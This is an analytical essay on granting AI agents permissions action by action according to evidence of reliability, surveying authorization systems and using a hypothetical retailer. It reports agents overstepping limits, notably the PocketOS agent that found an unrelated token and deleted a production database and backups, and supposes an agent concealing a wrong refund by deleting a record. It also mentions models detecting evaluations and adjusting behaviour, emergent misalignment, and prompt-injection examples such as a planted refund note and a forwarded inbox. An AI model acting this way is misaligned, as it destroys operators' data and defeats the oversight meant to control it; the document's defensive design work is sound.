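# Granting AI agents permission action by action, on evidence of reliability

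## Permission to act and the case for granting it action by action

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and issuing requests to outside software. Each request is a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines as a structured request to run a named function with particular parameters, such as refund(order 512, 40 dollars). The model only writes the request, and other software carries it out. The enforcement point is software between the two that can allow or block the call. A permission is what this surrounding system allows the agent to do.

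Companies have begun to let AI agents handle money and change records. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes customer service agents that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records with no person involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports three additions to Amazon's AI agents for customer service.

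Whole-model approval is a single verdict on a model or agent that covers everything it may then do. With action-level permission, a company instead grants permission separately for each kind of action, based on evidence about that kind of action.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

Permission is also distinct from capability and autonomy. Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Autonomy is how far the agent may use a permission without a person approving each use. Each of the three can increase or decrease without the others changing, though people often confuse them.

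*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at ExxonMobil that helps engineers interpret some 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The company rates the system as able to plan, call tools and complete tasks, but only lets it advise. Engineers make every consequential decision, partly because installing equipment of the wrong size in a well is irreversible.

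An agent can have permission without capability or autonomy. For example, a weak model might hold an administrator's login to a code repository but be unable to write a change that runs, and have to wait for a person to confirm each attempt. Autonomy is harder to isolate, because an agent needs at least one permission to act autonomously. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the nearest case, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application without supervision.

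Autonomy is set in the software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of that software, describes autonomy as adjustable for each task and tool. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, likewise treats an agent's tools as determining what it can do in the world and its configuration as determining its autonomy. An operator can therefore let an agent issue refunds unattended but require approval for deletions, using the same model for both.

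### One retailer, two ways of deciding

Suppose an online retailer has an agent that can refund customers, delete account records and merge changes into its website's code. During a trial, staff check every call the agent makes. They sort the calls into action classes, which are groups that the permission rules treat alike, and count the wrong or harmful calls in each class.

| Action class | Uses in trial | Wrong or harmful | Action-level decision |
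|---|---|---|---|
| Refund under 50 dollars | 4,000 | 3 | Runs unattended |
| Delete an account record | 60 | 0 | A person confirms each one |
| Merge a code change | 200 | 18 | Agent proposes, a person merges |

A single decision would have to cover all of the agent's actions. A reviewer might approve the agent because it made only 21 mistakes in 4,260 calls, about 0.5%. But nearly all those calls were refunds, and approval would also allow merges, which go wrong 9% of the time. A stricter reviewer might require even the worst class of action to pass, and so refuse the agent altogether. The retailer would then lose a refund service that made a mistake about once in 1,300 uses.

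Action-level permission lets the retailer decide separately for each class of action. It sets a tolerable failure rate for each class, meaning the highest share of wrong or harmful uses it will accept, and compares the agent's record with that rate. The agent meets the rate for refunds but not for merges, though it can still do useful work short of merging. GitHub's coding agent already has a similar limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, reports that the agent is allowed to push changes to a dedicated branch but not directly to the default one.

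The table has the least evidence for deletions, which are the action the retailer is least able to undo. A reader skimming the table would still pick out sixty deletions with no failure as the best result.

OpenAI's risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is an example of whole-model approval. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. OpenAI (2026) kept that policy as its foundation when it published a further governance framework in May. OpenAI wrote these documents to address the most serious risks from advanced AI, not to settle whether a shop's agent may delete an account. A retailer would be mistaken to treat a model's release as an answer to that question.

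### The argument in five premises

The case for action-level permission runs as follows.

1. The system that grants permissions can tell actions apart.
2. Reliability differs enough between actions that one verdict misleads.
3. An operator can gather enough evidence on an action at bearable cost.
4. That evidence predicts how the agent behaves after the grant.
5. The operator can enforce the limits and adjust them.

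If all five hold, an operator is better off granting each power separately, based on the evidence for that power, than approving the agent as a whole. Any of the five can fail, and the consequences depend on which one does.

A July 2026 news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. Antipov draws a lesson about the consequences of unlimited rights, but the incident also bears on how records of reliability are kept. The same command may delete a test database, which is routine, or a live one, which can be ruinous. If the system that grants permission checks only the command, it puts both deletions in one class, and a long run of harmless deletions in testing counts as evidence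 that the agent can be trusted to delete live databases. Without premise 1, therefore, the evidence is not about any particular power.

The distinctive part of the proposal depends on Premise 2. Suppose the retailer's agent failed at the same rate on refunds, deletions and merges. The retailer should still guard deletions more closely, because a mistaken deletion does more harm. But it could work that out from a list of consequences, without a record of how the agent performs on each action. Sorting actions by stakes is an old and sensible practice. Testing each action separately is worth the trouble only if reliability also varies between actions.

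The case for granting permission action by action is weakened less if evidence proves too hard to gather. Rare actions build up a record slowly, so the retailer might wait years before it knew enough about deletions to stop checking them. With only sixty deletions, it could easily keep a clerk checking them. The problem is more serious where the agent is worth having only because it works faster than people can check. There the operator must either give up that benefit or grant permission without enough evidence.

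If premise 4 fails, an accurate record of the agent's past behavior doesn't justify the operator in relying on it in future. OpenAI had a version of this problem with a model for long-running tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that the agent's runs in an evaluation should match those in real deployment in kind and length.

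Evidence of reliability can also become outdated while the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent evaluated under stated assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption invalidates those assumptions without changing the model or its tools. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent is then limited to smaller positions, trades that a person must approve, or recommendations only. It can regain authority when new evidence justifies it.

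Premise 5 covers both enforcing limits and adjusting them. A limit that isn't enforced is only an instruction that the model may or may not follow. Limits also need adjusting when the reasons for them no longer hold, and the timing of a change matters. In another of Shajari's examples, the system authorises an order and puts it in a queue, but new evidence cuts the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. Software that treats everything in the queue as already approved will still execute the order. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and having the enforcement point reject any order with an old number. The tests of this design covered only trading and used a simulated broker.

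Enforcing rules at each call doesn't catch everything either. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a call can satisfy every rule even when the evidence behind the task is out of date. For example, an agent might issue a refund within the retailer's limit for a return that the customer has since cancelled. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in practice, though it expects wider adoption.

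### Earlier ideas

Limiting a program's access is a much older idea than AI agents. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. The proposal adds that an agent must also have shown that it uses that access safely.

*AgentTrust* (2026) takes a similar approach, arguing that trust is shifting from the agent to the individual action. Its guardrail intercepts each tool call and allows it, warns, blocks it or refers it to a person. A system can use both this guardrail and action-level permissions. The guardrail checks each call as the agent makes it, while the operator grants an action-level permission in advance for a whole class of calls, based on the agent's record.

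The best-known scale of autonomy, from Feng and colleagues, has five levels defined by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and at level 3 a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle or proposes a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers can choose the level deliberately, whatever the agent's capability.

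They also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. A new tool or environment can void the certificate. Testers would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add user involvement round by round until it reached a required success rate. The certificate would rest on evidence, as the proposal for action-by-action permission requires, but it would set one maximum level for the whole agent. The retailer's agent issues refunds alone but stops for approval before every deletion. Level 4 allows this because the user can list in advance the actions that need approval, but certifying an agent at Level 4 does not determine which actions belong on the list.

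Zheng and colleagues object that the five levels come with no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it more freedom. They first rate capability, which sets an upper bound, and then choose an allowed level by weighing impact, reversibility and accountability. Besides the oil-field adviser, they describe an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole workflows unsupervised, but the company supervises it because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt the data systems that depend on it. Both systems operate one level below what their capability would permit. The allowed level again applies to a whole system, but Zheng and colleagues expect individual workflows in the advisory system to gain autonomy as methods for verifying them improve, which would be an early form of action-level permission.

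The most fully developed similar proposal is a framework from Google DeepMind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) matches the form of permission to the stakes of the task. For routine, reversible work, an agent can hold standing permissions, which last across tasks, based on credentials such as a safety certificate or a sufficient reputation. In high-stakes settings such as healthcare, permissions are risk-adaptive, meaning the agent gets access only when it needs it and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The framework is this strict because an outsider can trick an agent with valid credentials into misusing them, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. Permissions can be as narrow as read-only access to certain rows of a database, and a sudden fall in the agent's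 reputation cancels them automatically.

Reputation also determines how much authority an agent gets, with caps on transaction value for agents with little trust. Published schemes for promoting agents in stages develop this idea further. But Tomašev and colleagues see a weakness in a general reputation, which an agent can inflate by taking only simple, low-risk tasks. The retailer's pooled 0.5% has the same flaw, even without deliberate inflation. One of their remedies is to replace the single score with a portfolio of credentials, each for a specific context, which is very close to using evidence by action class.

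### The case for judging the whole model

The rival view holds that people should approve the model rather than individual actions such as refunding or deleting, because reliability depends on the model's honesty, carefulness and willingness to deceive, which it brings to every task.

The best evidence for this is emergent misalignment, the finding that further training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces such changes to a shared structure inside the model that existed before the harmful training. The internal patterns for misbehaviour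 in different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding the pattern to a model that had not had this training was enough to make it misbehave.

*The persona selection model*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, compares a language model to an author who can voice a wide range of characters. The assistant that people talk to is one of them. If training changes that character, its handling of refunds, deletions and merges would probably change together.

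Tomašev and colleagues note that in controlled experiments, frontier models have detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. If a model did this, the test evidence for every class of action would be unreliable, so keeping a separate record for each class would not help.

This objection is serious, but it proves less than it may seem to. The damage from narrow training is broad "yet uneven", as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) put it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, argues against single scores because they hide the pattern of failure. It cites work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. In these experiments, researchers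 also deliberately trained the bad dispositions into the models. The retailer's eighteen bad merges look much more like ordinary lack of skill, and how well an agent writes code is no guide to how well it handles refunds.

A company can approve a model first and then grant it powers one at a time. Software practitioners already seem to consider both the tool as a whole and the actions it can take. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake.

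How far a mistake should count depends on its cause. If the retailer's agent breaks the checkout page because it misread a piece of code, the retailer has reason to distrust its merges. If the agent deletes a customer's record to hide a wrong refund, that is evidence about the model itself, and the retailer should withdraw every permission the agent holds. OpenAI responded to the failures of its long-running model on that larger scale, by pausing all internal deployment of the model.

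## What counts as one action

Premise 1 requires the system that grants permissions to distinguish between actions. "Refund", "delete" and "merge" are too coarse for that. A 20 dollar refund and a 20,000 dollar refund are the same tool call with a different amount. Deleting a scratch file does no harm, but deleting a production table that the live shop reads from can stop sales for a day. A merge into a side branch of the code has no effect until someone uses that branch, whereas a merge into a protected branch, which a repository guards with extra rules, may change what customers see within minutes.

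In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. According to the founder's account, reposted in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which it had no permission to do. It searched for a token, a string that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the hosting company's system accepted it for any operation, including deleting production volumes. PocketOS meant the token to cover one action class, "domain changes",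 but no enforcement point applied that limit.

### Where a rule can draw the line

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels at which an operator can narrow an agent's access. The first is the tool inventory, meaning which tools the agent can see. The retailer could leave out the deletion tool. The second is the single invocation, where a rule allows a tool only if the current step needs it. An agent answering a question about delivery times has no need to issue a refund. The third is the arguments of a call, where a rule checks the order, recipient, amount or file path. The fourth is returned data, where a rule controls how much of a tool's output reaches the model. An order lookup, for example, might leave out the customer's card details. The fifth is delegation, where a rule stops a sub-agent from receiving more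 authority than its part of the task requires.

An operator can use several of these at once. Limiting which tools the agent has is the simplest, but Surapani and colleagues point out that it leaves every remaining tool with broad powers and does not check whether the arguments of a permitted call are safe. The stakes of a refund or deletion depend mostly on those arguments.

When an agent delegates a task, rules that check each call separately cannot enforce a limit on the whole task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent authorised to buy one item. It passes the job to two sub-agents, each limited to one item. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. The paper proposes a shared count, with each sub-agent required to reserve the item before buying it. The system checks the count and makes the reservation in one indivisible step,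 so that both sub-agents cannot claim the last item. The limit then applies to the task, whichever agent carries it out.

A limit can also be lost between one system and the next. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that lets the agent send any mail. Because that credential is valid, the mail service would also accept a request to send a different document to Bob. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved policy permits, a condition the PocketOS token fell far short of.

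### Rules that match on arguments

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software for evaluating models, supports argument-level rules. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, an approval policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, can specify patterns that the tool's arguments must match, and either approves matching calls automatically or sends them to a person or a custom program for approval. Inspect rejects any call that no rule covers.

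One sample policy divides calls to a single tool into two action classes without changing the tool. The tool lets a model operate a computer, and its "action" argument gives the type of operation. The policy sends a call to a person if the action is "key", meaning a key combination such as a shortcut, or if it ends in "_click", which covers left clicks, right clicks and all other clicks. It approves every other call automatically.

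However, Inspect converts numbers to text before matching them against these patterns, so 10 and 10.0 count as different values, and there is no pattern for "less than 50". To enforce the class "refund under 50 dollars", the retailer would need a custom approver that compares the amount as a number.

Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses for agents' tools, can make that comparison directly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of 500 dollars or less. The rule, however, tests whether the amount is *less than* 500, so it would stop John from processing a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The mistake is harmless because it errs towards refusal, but a one-character difference in the code means that the software enforces a different class of actions from the one described.

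AWS's *Schema constraints* limits a rule of this kind to the call's input fields and information about the caller's identity. A sample refund call from AWS has three fields: an order number, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product". The rule can test all three, but it cannot test whether this customer has reported five defective products this month, because that information is in the retailer's database. The retailer could add a field for customer history, but if the agent fills it in, the agent is choosing the class of its own call. Surapani and colleagues warn about decisions that rest on information from the model they are supposed to govern. The retailer's own software should look up the history from the order number instead. AWS also offers rules that depend on earlier calls, such as one that permits a transfer only to an account the agent has looked up within the past hour.

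*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Each application supplies a function that determines which permissions a call needs, and the system allows the call only if the agent's permissions cover all of them. In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read June could not read July or add an event on 29 June. The same permission applied whether the agent used the calendar's programming interface or its web page.

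A developer still has to decide how finely to divide the resource. For a call that reads the calendar from 1 January to 15 February, the developer can require permission for exactly 46 days or for two whole months, and AC4A will enforce either. Under the usual convention, permission to "write" to a date covers both changing one event and deleting another on the same day. Limits on amounts are also awkward because, as Sharma and Grossman note, "checkout under 200 dollars" would have to be a separate type of resource from "checkout".

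### Shells and browsers

All of this assumes that the arguments describe the action. That assumption fails when an agent can use a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, as many coding agents can. The enforcement point receives every command through the same tool, as a string of text that can make the computer do almost anything. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rule Bash(*) matches every shell command, according to Anthropic's documentation. Operators can write narrower rules. The sample settings in a UT Austin lecture let the agent run commands that begin with "git status", which reports changes to code, but require it to ask before "git push", which sends them elsewhere.

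Narrow permission rules multiply quickly, and when users give up on them, the result can be less control than a coarse rule would have given. *Stop asking me* (2026), a practitioner's account of configuring Claude Code, describes templates with more than 80 patterns and a week of trying different colons, spaces and wildcards. Many of the commands were compound, such as a single line that changed directory, fetched updates and listed the recent ones. The permission prompts continued, and the practitioner replaced all the rules with one broad allowance.

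Even careful patterns must account for the shell's grammar. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model, lists among its open problems how to parse a command exactly as the shell will. A perfect parser would still not cover the code that the command starts.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", an ordinary command for the purpose. What "clean" does depends on a file in the project, so the same command could delete the build folder in one workspace and the source code and repository history in another. A rule based only on the command's text cannot distinguish these cases, because the text is identical.

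The Caper system classifies commands by their effects. It takes a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A separate AI model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

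To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command started a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the record of effects and 1.0% with it. With the record, it still blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. So software can tell these actions apart if it has a record of their effects. However, Caper can only undo changes inside its workspace, so it can't recover money the retailer has refunded.

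An operator can also restrict what commands can reach instead of trying to classify them. Guidance from the University of Vermont distinguishes permission rules, which Claude Code checks before a tool runs, from a sandbox, in which the operating system confines a command and every process it starts. If a sandbox contains only scratch files and has no network connection, "any shell command" becomes a reasonable action class, because even the most harmful command can do little damage there.

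Browsers pose the same problem, because a click is one kind of call whether it lands on "Cancel" or on "Pay". *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) separates rules about page elements from rules about behaviour. Software can check exactly whether an agent clicked the "Post" button, but a rule against impersonating an administrator covers a vaguer and more complex set of actions.

For web pages, Sharma and Grossman use the first kind of rule. A file for each page lists which elements belong to which resource and action, and the system covers forbidden elements with a dark box before the agent sees the page. These files go out of date when a site changes its layout, and Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining them the design's most significant practical limitation. Any element missing from the file stays visible and needs no permission. If a site added a "Delete account" button, the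 agent could press it until someone updated the file. Inspect rejects anything that no rule covers, which is safer but causes more interruptions.

### Sorting commands into 33 classes

Designers of these systems have not agreed on how many classes of action to use. *Sema Code* (2026) divides everything a coding agent does into four types of operation: file edits, shell commands, internal skills and calls to outside services. *CARE* (2026) sorts shell commands alone into nine risk classes, plus one for commands it doesn't recognise.

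*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) is the most detailed attempt, and sorts commands into 33 "consequence classes". Taneja and Weber both work for Pheo Inc., which develops and sells the gate they evaluate, and they measured no competing product. They have published the list of classes, but the tests that assign a command to a class are proprietary, so outsiders can run the software and check its answers but can't read the tests.

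The classes follow what an agent's tools can do. Writing a file falls into one of several classes, depending on whether the file's path suggests documentation, tests, business logic or dependencies. Shell commands have a generic class and three more dangerous ones, for executing code from a remote source, reading credentials and destroying data. Other classes cover deployments, merges and changes to access rights. Each class has a severity rank, and the 13 ranked 75 or higher always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record.

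A program called the resolver assigns each command to a class. It has a test for each class and works as follows:

class(*c*) = the most severe class *k* whose test *c* passes, or generic shell execution if *c* passes none.

A line that lists a folder and then wipes a disk therefore counts as destruction. The second half of the definition ensures that every command gets a class. The resolver reads only the text of the command and uses no AI model, so within one release the same command always gets the same class. Taneja and Weber checked this by running 200 commands with two different approval histories, and every command got the same class with both. An attacker can't change a command's class by writing reassuring documentation, because the resolver never reads the documentation.

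The gate keeps a separate record for each pair of resource and class. An agent may earn the right to write documentation unattended in one repository but still have to ask in another, and it can never earn the right to read a credential file in either. Taneja and Weber give a formula for the length of the clean run each record needs.

They then asked whether anyone could predict an agent's action classes from its instructions. They had Claude Sonnet 5 follow each of 39 skills, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs, inside a disposable container. It ran 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation. Another 92 were new combinations whose class did appear there. The remaining 50, or 34.7%, had a class that did not appear in any of the documentation's code blocks (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 43.1%).

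All 50 belonged to the generic shell class, and they came from 14 of the 39 skills. The agent's rewording never produced a more severe class than the documentation contained, so there is little reason to think that reading the instructions beforehand would miss dangerous classes. An operator still has good reason to classify each command when the agent issues it, since reading the instructions beforehand would miss about a third.

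The generic class is a bigger worry for premise 1. In a companion experiment with 53 skills, the gate interrupted the agent 170 times, 145 of them for generic shell commands. So the record that grows fastest is for a class of commands that share only the fact that they matched nothing more specific. An agent could build a long clean record in this class by running version checks, then use the resulting permission to run a script that nobody has read. Both commands in Wu and colleagues' example might well fall into this class.

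The resolver also makes mistakes with commands it does recognise. Taneja and Weber checked by hand 100 skills whose documentation it had flagged for a severe class, and judged 92 of the flags correct. In two of the eight errors, the resolver had treated "gh pr merge", GitHub's command for merging a proposed change, as a merge into a protected branch, though nothing in the documentation established which branch would receive the change. In a separate test, on commands rewritten without changing their effect, the resolver recognised an average of 52% per rewriting technique, and 75% of all cases. It also cannot detect effects that arise from several commands together.

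Software has to query the repository to find out whether a branch is protected. Zhou and Zhang propose a more general source for such facts, which they call an effect contract. It is an explicit description of what a given tool may read, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. The enforcement point could then classify a call by its possible effects. Someone has to keep the contract current, because a tool's effects can change while its name and arguments stay the same, for example if it starts forwarding data to an outside company.

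### How finely to divide refunds

If the retailer can distinguish any cases it likes, it still has to choose how many classes to have. A broad class pools unlike cases, so its record may describe none of them well. Splitting it into narrower classes groups similar cases together, but may leave too few in each to judge the agent's reliability.

Suppose the retailer runs a second trial, with 900 refunds of 50 to 500 dollars and 100 above 500 dollars, and combines it with the 4,000 refunds under 50 dollars from the first trial. It considers splitting these 5,000 refunds by amount, by type of customer (new, returning or trade) and by reason (item damaged, wrong item, never arrived or changed mind). New customers receive 10% of refunds at every size, returning customers 70% and trade customers 20%. "Never arrived" accounts for 20% of refunds, damaged and wrong items for 25% each, and "changed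 mind" for 30%.

| Refunds split by | Classes | Average uses per class | Uses in the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Amount | 3 | 1,667 | 100 |
| Amount and customer | 9 | 556 | 10 |
| Amount, customer and reason | 36 | 139 | 2 |

The full split can show that mistakes are concentrated in one class, which the pooled record hides. If all three of the agent's mistakes on small refunds were payments to new customers who said that a parcel never arrived, and that class has only 80 uses, its failure rate is 3.75%, fifty times the pooled rate of 0.075%. The retailer would want to know that before letting the agent handle such claims alone.

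But 20 of the 36 classes have fewer than 59 uses. Taneja and Weber's formula requires at least 59 uses without a failure, even if the operator will tolerate one failure in twenty. Those 20 classes hold only 370 of the 5,000 refunds, but they include every refund above 500 dollars, so the evidence is thinnest where a mistake costs the most. Failure rates measured on so few uses are also erratic. A single mistake in the rarest class would give it a failure rate of 50%.

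Of the three ways to split the refund action, amount is the most reliable, because the payment system pays the same figure that the rule checked. An agent could still get round the limit by paying 900 dollars as twenty refunds of 45, so the retailer also needs to limit the total refunded on each order. Customer type is reliable if the retailer's software looks it up. The reason for the refund is the least reliable, because the customer supplies it and the agent writes it down. Once customers discover that damaged goods bring an instant refund, more of them will falsely report damage.

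Taneja and Weber also have to choose whether to pool evidence across resources. Twenty of their classes can eventually run unattended, so a company with ten repositories could need 200 separate records. They acknowledge that pooling the evidence for a class across repositories would reduce the number of approvals, but they prefer separate records so that trust earned in one repository doesn't carry over to another where the agent is untested. That seems too strict for a large company with many similar repositories, where some pooling would be worth the risk for low-stakes classes such as documentation edits.

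The retailer can decide from the stakes alone, without a record, that refunds above 500 dollars deserve a person's attention. For smaller refunds, it can split by amount and customer type, which leaves at least 90 uses in every class, and keep the reason for each refund as a note for whoever reviews the claims. It should also check how many of the sixty deletions removed test accounts. If 55 did, the agent's record of deleting real customers contains only five deletions.

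## Least privilege and temporary extra access

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database using a token that gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Railway has since recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version of the incident. Railway offers four kinds of credential. An account token covers every workspace in the account, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or even one environment within it, such as a test copy. The fourth kind uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an outside app specific permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made it the easiest to create.

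The deletion also took effect at once, because the agent called an older programming interface that didn't delay deletions. Volumes deleted from Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Railway has now added a delay to the older interface.

The agent was working in a test environment and did not need production data. A token limited to that environment would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent decided to do. Evidence about the agent's reliability probably would not have stopped it. The agent's record gave no grounds for letting it delete volumes, but nobody at PocketOS had considered giving it that power, which came with the token it found. Replit had drawn a similar lesson nine months earlier. After its own coding agent deleted data from a live database, the company responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones (Fortune, 2025).

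In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". PocketOS's token broke this rule. They also held that software should check every access to every object, and that protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine, a standard that Railway's setup process did not meet.

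Few organisations follow the rule. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

### The confused deputy

A program that has only the access its job requires can still use that access on behalf of the wrong person. Suppose a customer who is returning a 40 dollar lamp, order 512, writes in the comments box that the retailer should also refund order 981 to the same card. The customer has no permission to issue refunds, but the retailer's agent does, because it has to refund the lamp. If the agent follows the note, the payment system pays the second refund too, because the request looks ordinary and comes from a login it accepts. Security researchers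 call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy here is the agent, which the customer has led to misuse the authority the retailer gave it.

The payment system is unlikely to catch this. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, an OAuth permission covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, and the receiving server cannot tell one use of it from another.

Capability-based security solves the problem by tying authority to a particular object. When the customer opens the return, the retailer's software issues a token that names order 512, allows one refund of up to 40 dollars and is impossible to forge. The agent must present this token with the call. It has no token for order 981, so the customer's note achieves nothing. With an ordinary login, by contrast, the agent can refund any order whose number it knows. (Researchers call such a token a "capability", which is unrelated to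 capability in the sense of what an agent is able to do.)

Software for building agents rarely works this way by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common frameworks treat exposing a tool to a model as authorising whatever the model does with it, even when the tool makes payments or sends email.

### Need and reliability

Least privilege limits an agent to the actions its task needs, and action-level permission also requires evidence that the agent performs each action reliably. An action can meet one requirement without meeting the other, and the retailer's agent provides an example of every combination.

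| Task | Access | Does the task need it? | Is the record good enough? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a return | Refund under 50 dollars | Yes | Yes: 3 wrong in 4,000 | Agent acts alone |
| Repair the checkout page | Merge a code change | Yes | No: 18 wrong in 200 | A person merges |
| Repair the checkout page | Refund under 50 dollars | No | Yes: 3 wrong in 4,000 | Withheld |
| Answer a delivery question | Delete an account record | No | No: too few real deletions | Withheld |

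An agent that needs access for a task should still have to show that it is reliable. For example, fixing a broken checkout page requires merging the repaired code, so giving an agent merge access satisfies least privilege, even if the agent breaks the site every time it merges.

Reliability does not justify giving an agent a permission its task doesn't need. If the agent were perfectly reliable, it would never issue a refund while repairing a web page, and the retailer would gain nothing by withholding the power, but the retailer's record cannot establish that the agent is that reliable. All 4,000 refunds came from tasks in which a customer was asking for money. The record shows how many of those refunds were wrong, but it covers no tasks in which the agent should have issued no refund at all. An attacker can create such a task by planting an instruction in a bug report. Since the agent doesn't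 need the refund power for the repair, even a very small risk is not worth taking.

Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues more strongly that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, no matter how it reasons or how good it is at evading controls. This is true only if the agent cannot get to the credential, but PocketOS's credential was in a file on the machine where the agent was working.

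The retailer should therefore first decide what access the agent needs, and then gather evidence of reliability only for that access. It can make the first decision before the agent has any track record.

Deciding which permissions a task needs can be difficult, because an agent chooses how to do the task. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process them on its own machine or send them to a hosted service, but sending them requires permission to disclose them to another party. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives a case from Microsoft's published tables in which either of two permissions is enough. Neither covers everything the other does, and Microsoft assigns both the same privilege level. The retailer would face the same choice if its agent could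 find a delivery address by reading either all orders or all customer profiles. The principle of least privilege would not determine which permission to grant, so the retailer would have to decide which data it would rather expose.

### Narrowing access while the agent works

People can't write new permissions by hand for every return and repair, so researchers have built systems that narrow an agent's access automatically. These systems have different starting points.

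In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. It does this before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The agent may only search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack.
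3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posts to that name.
4. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error to the agent.

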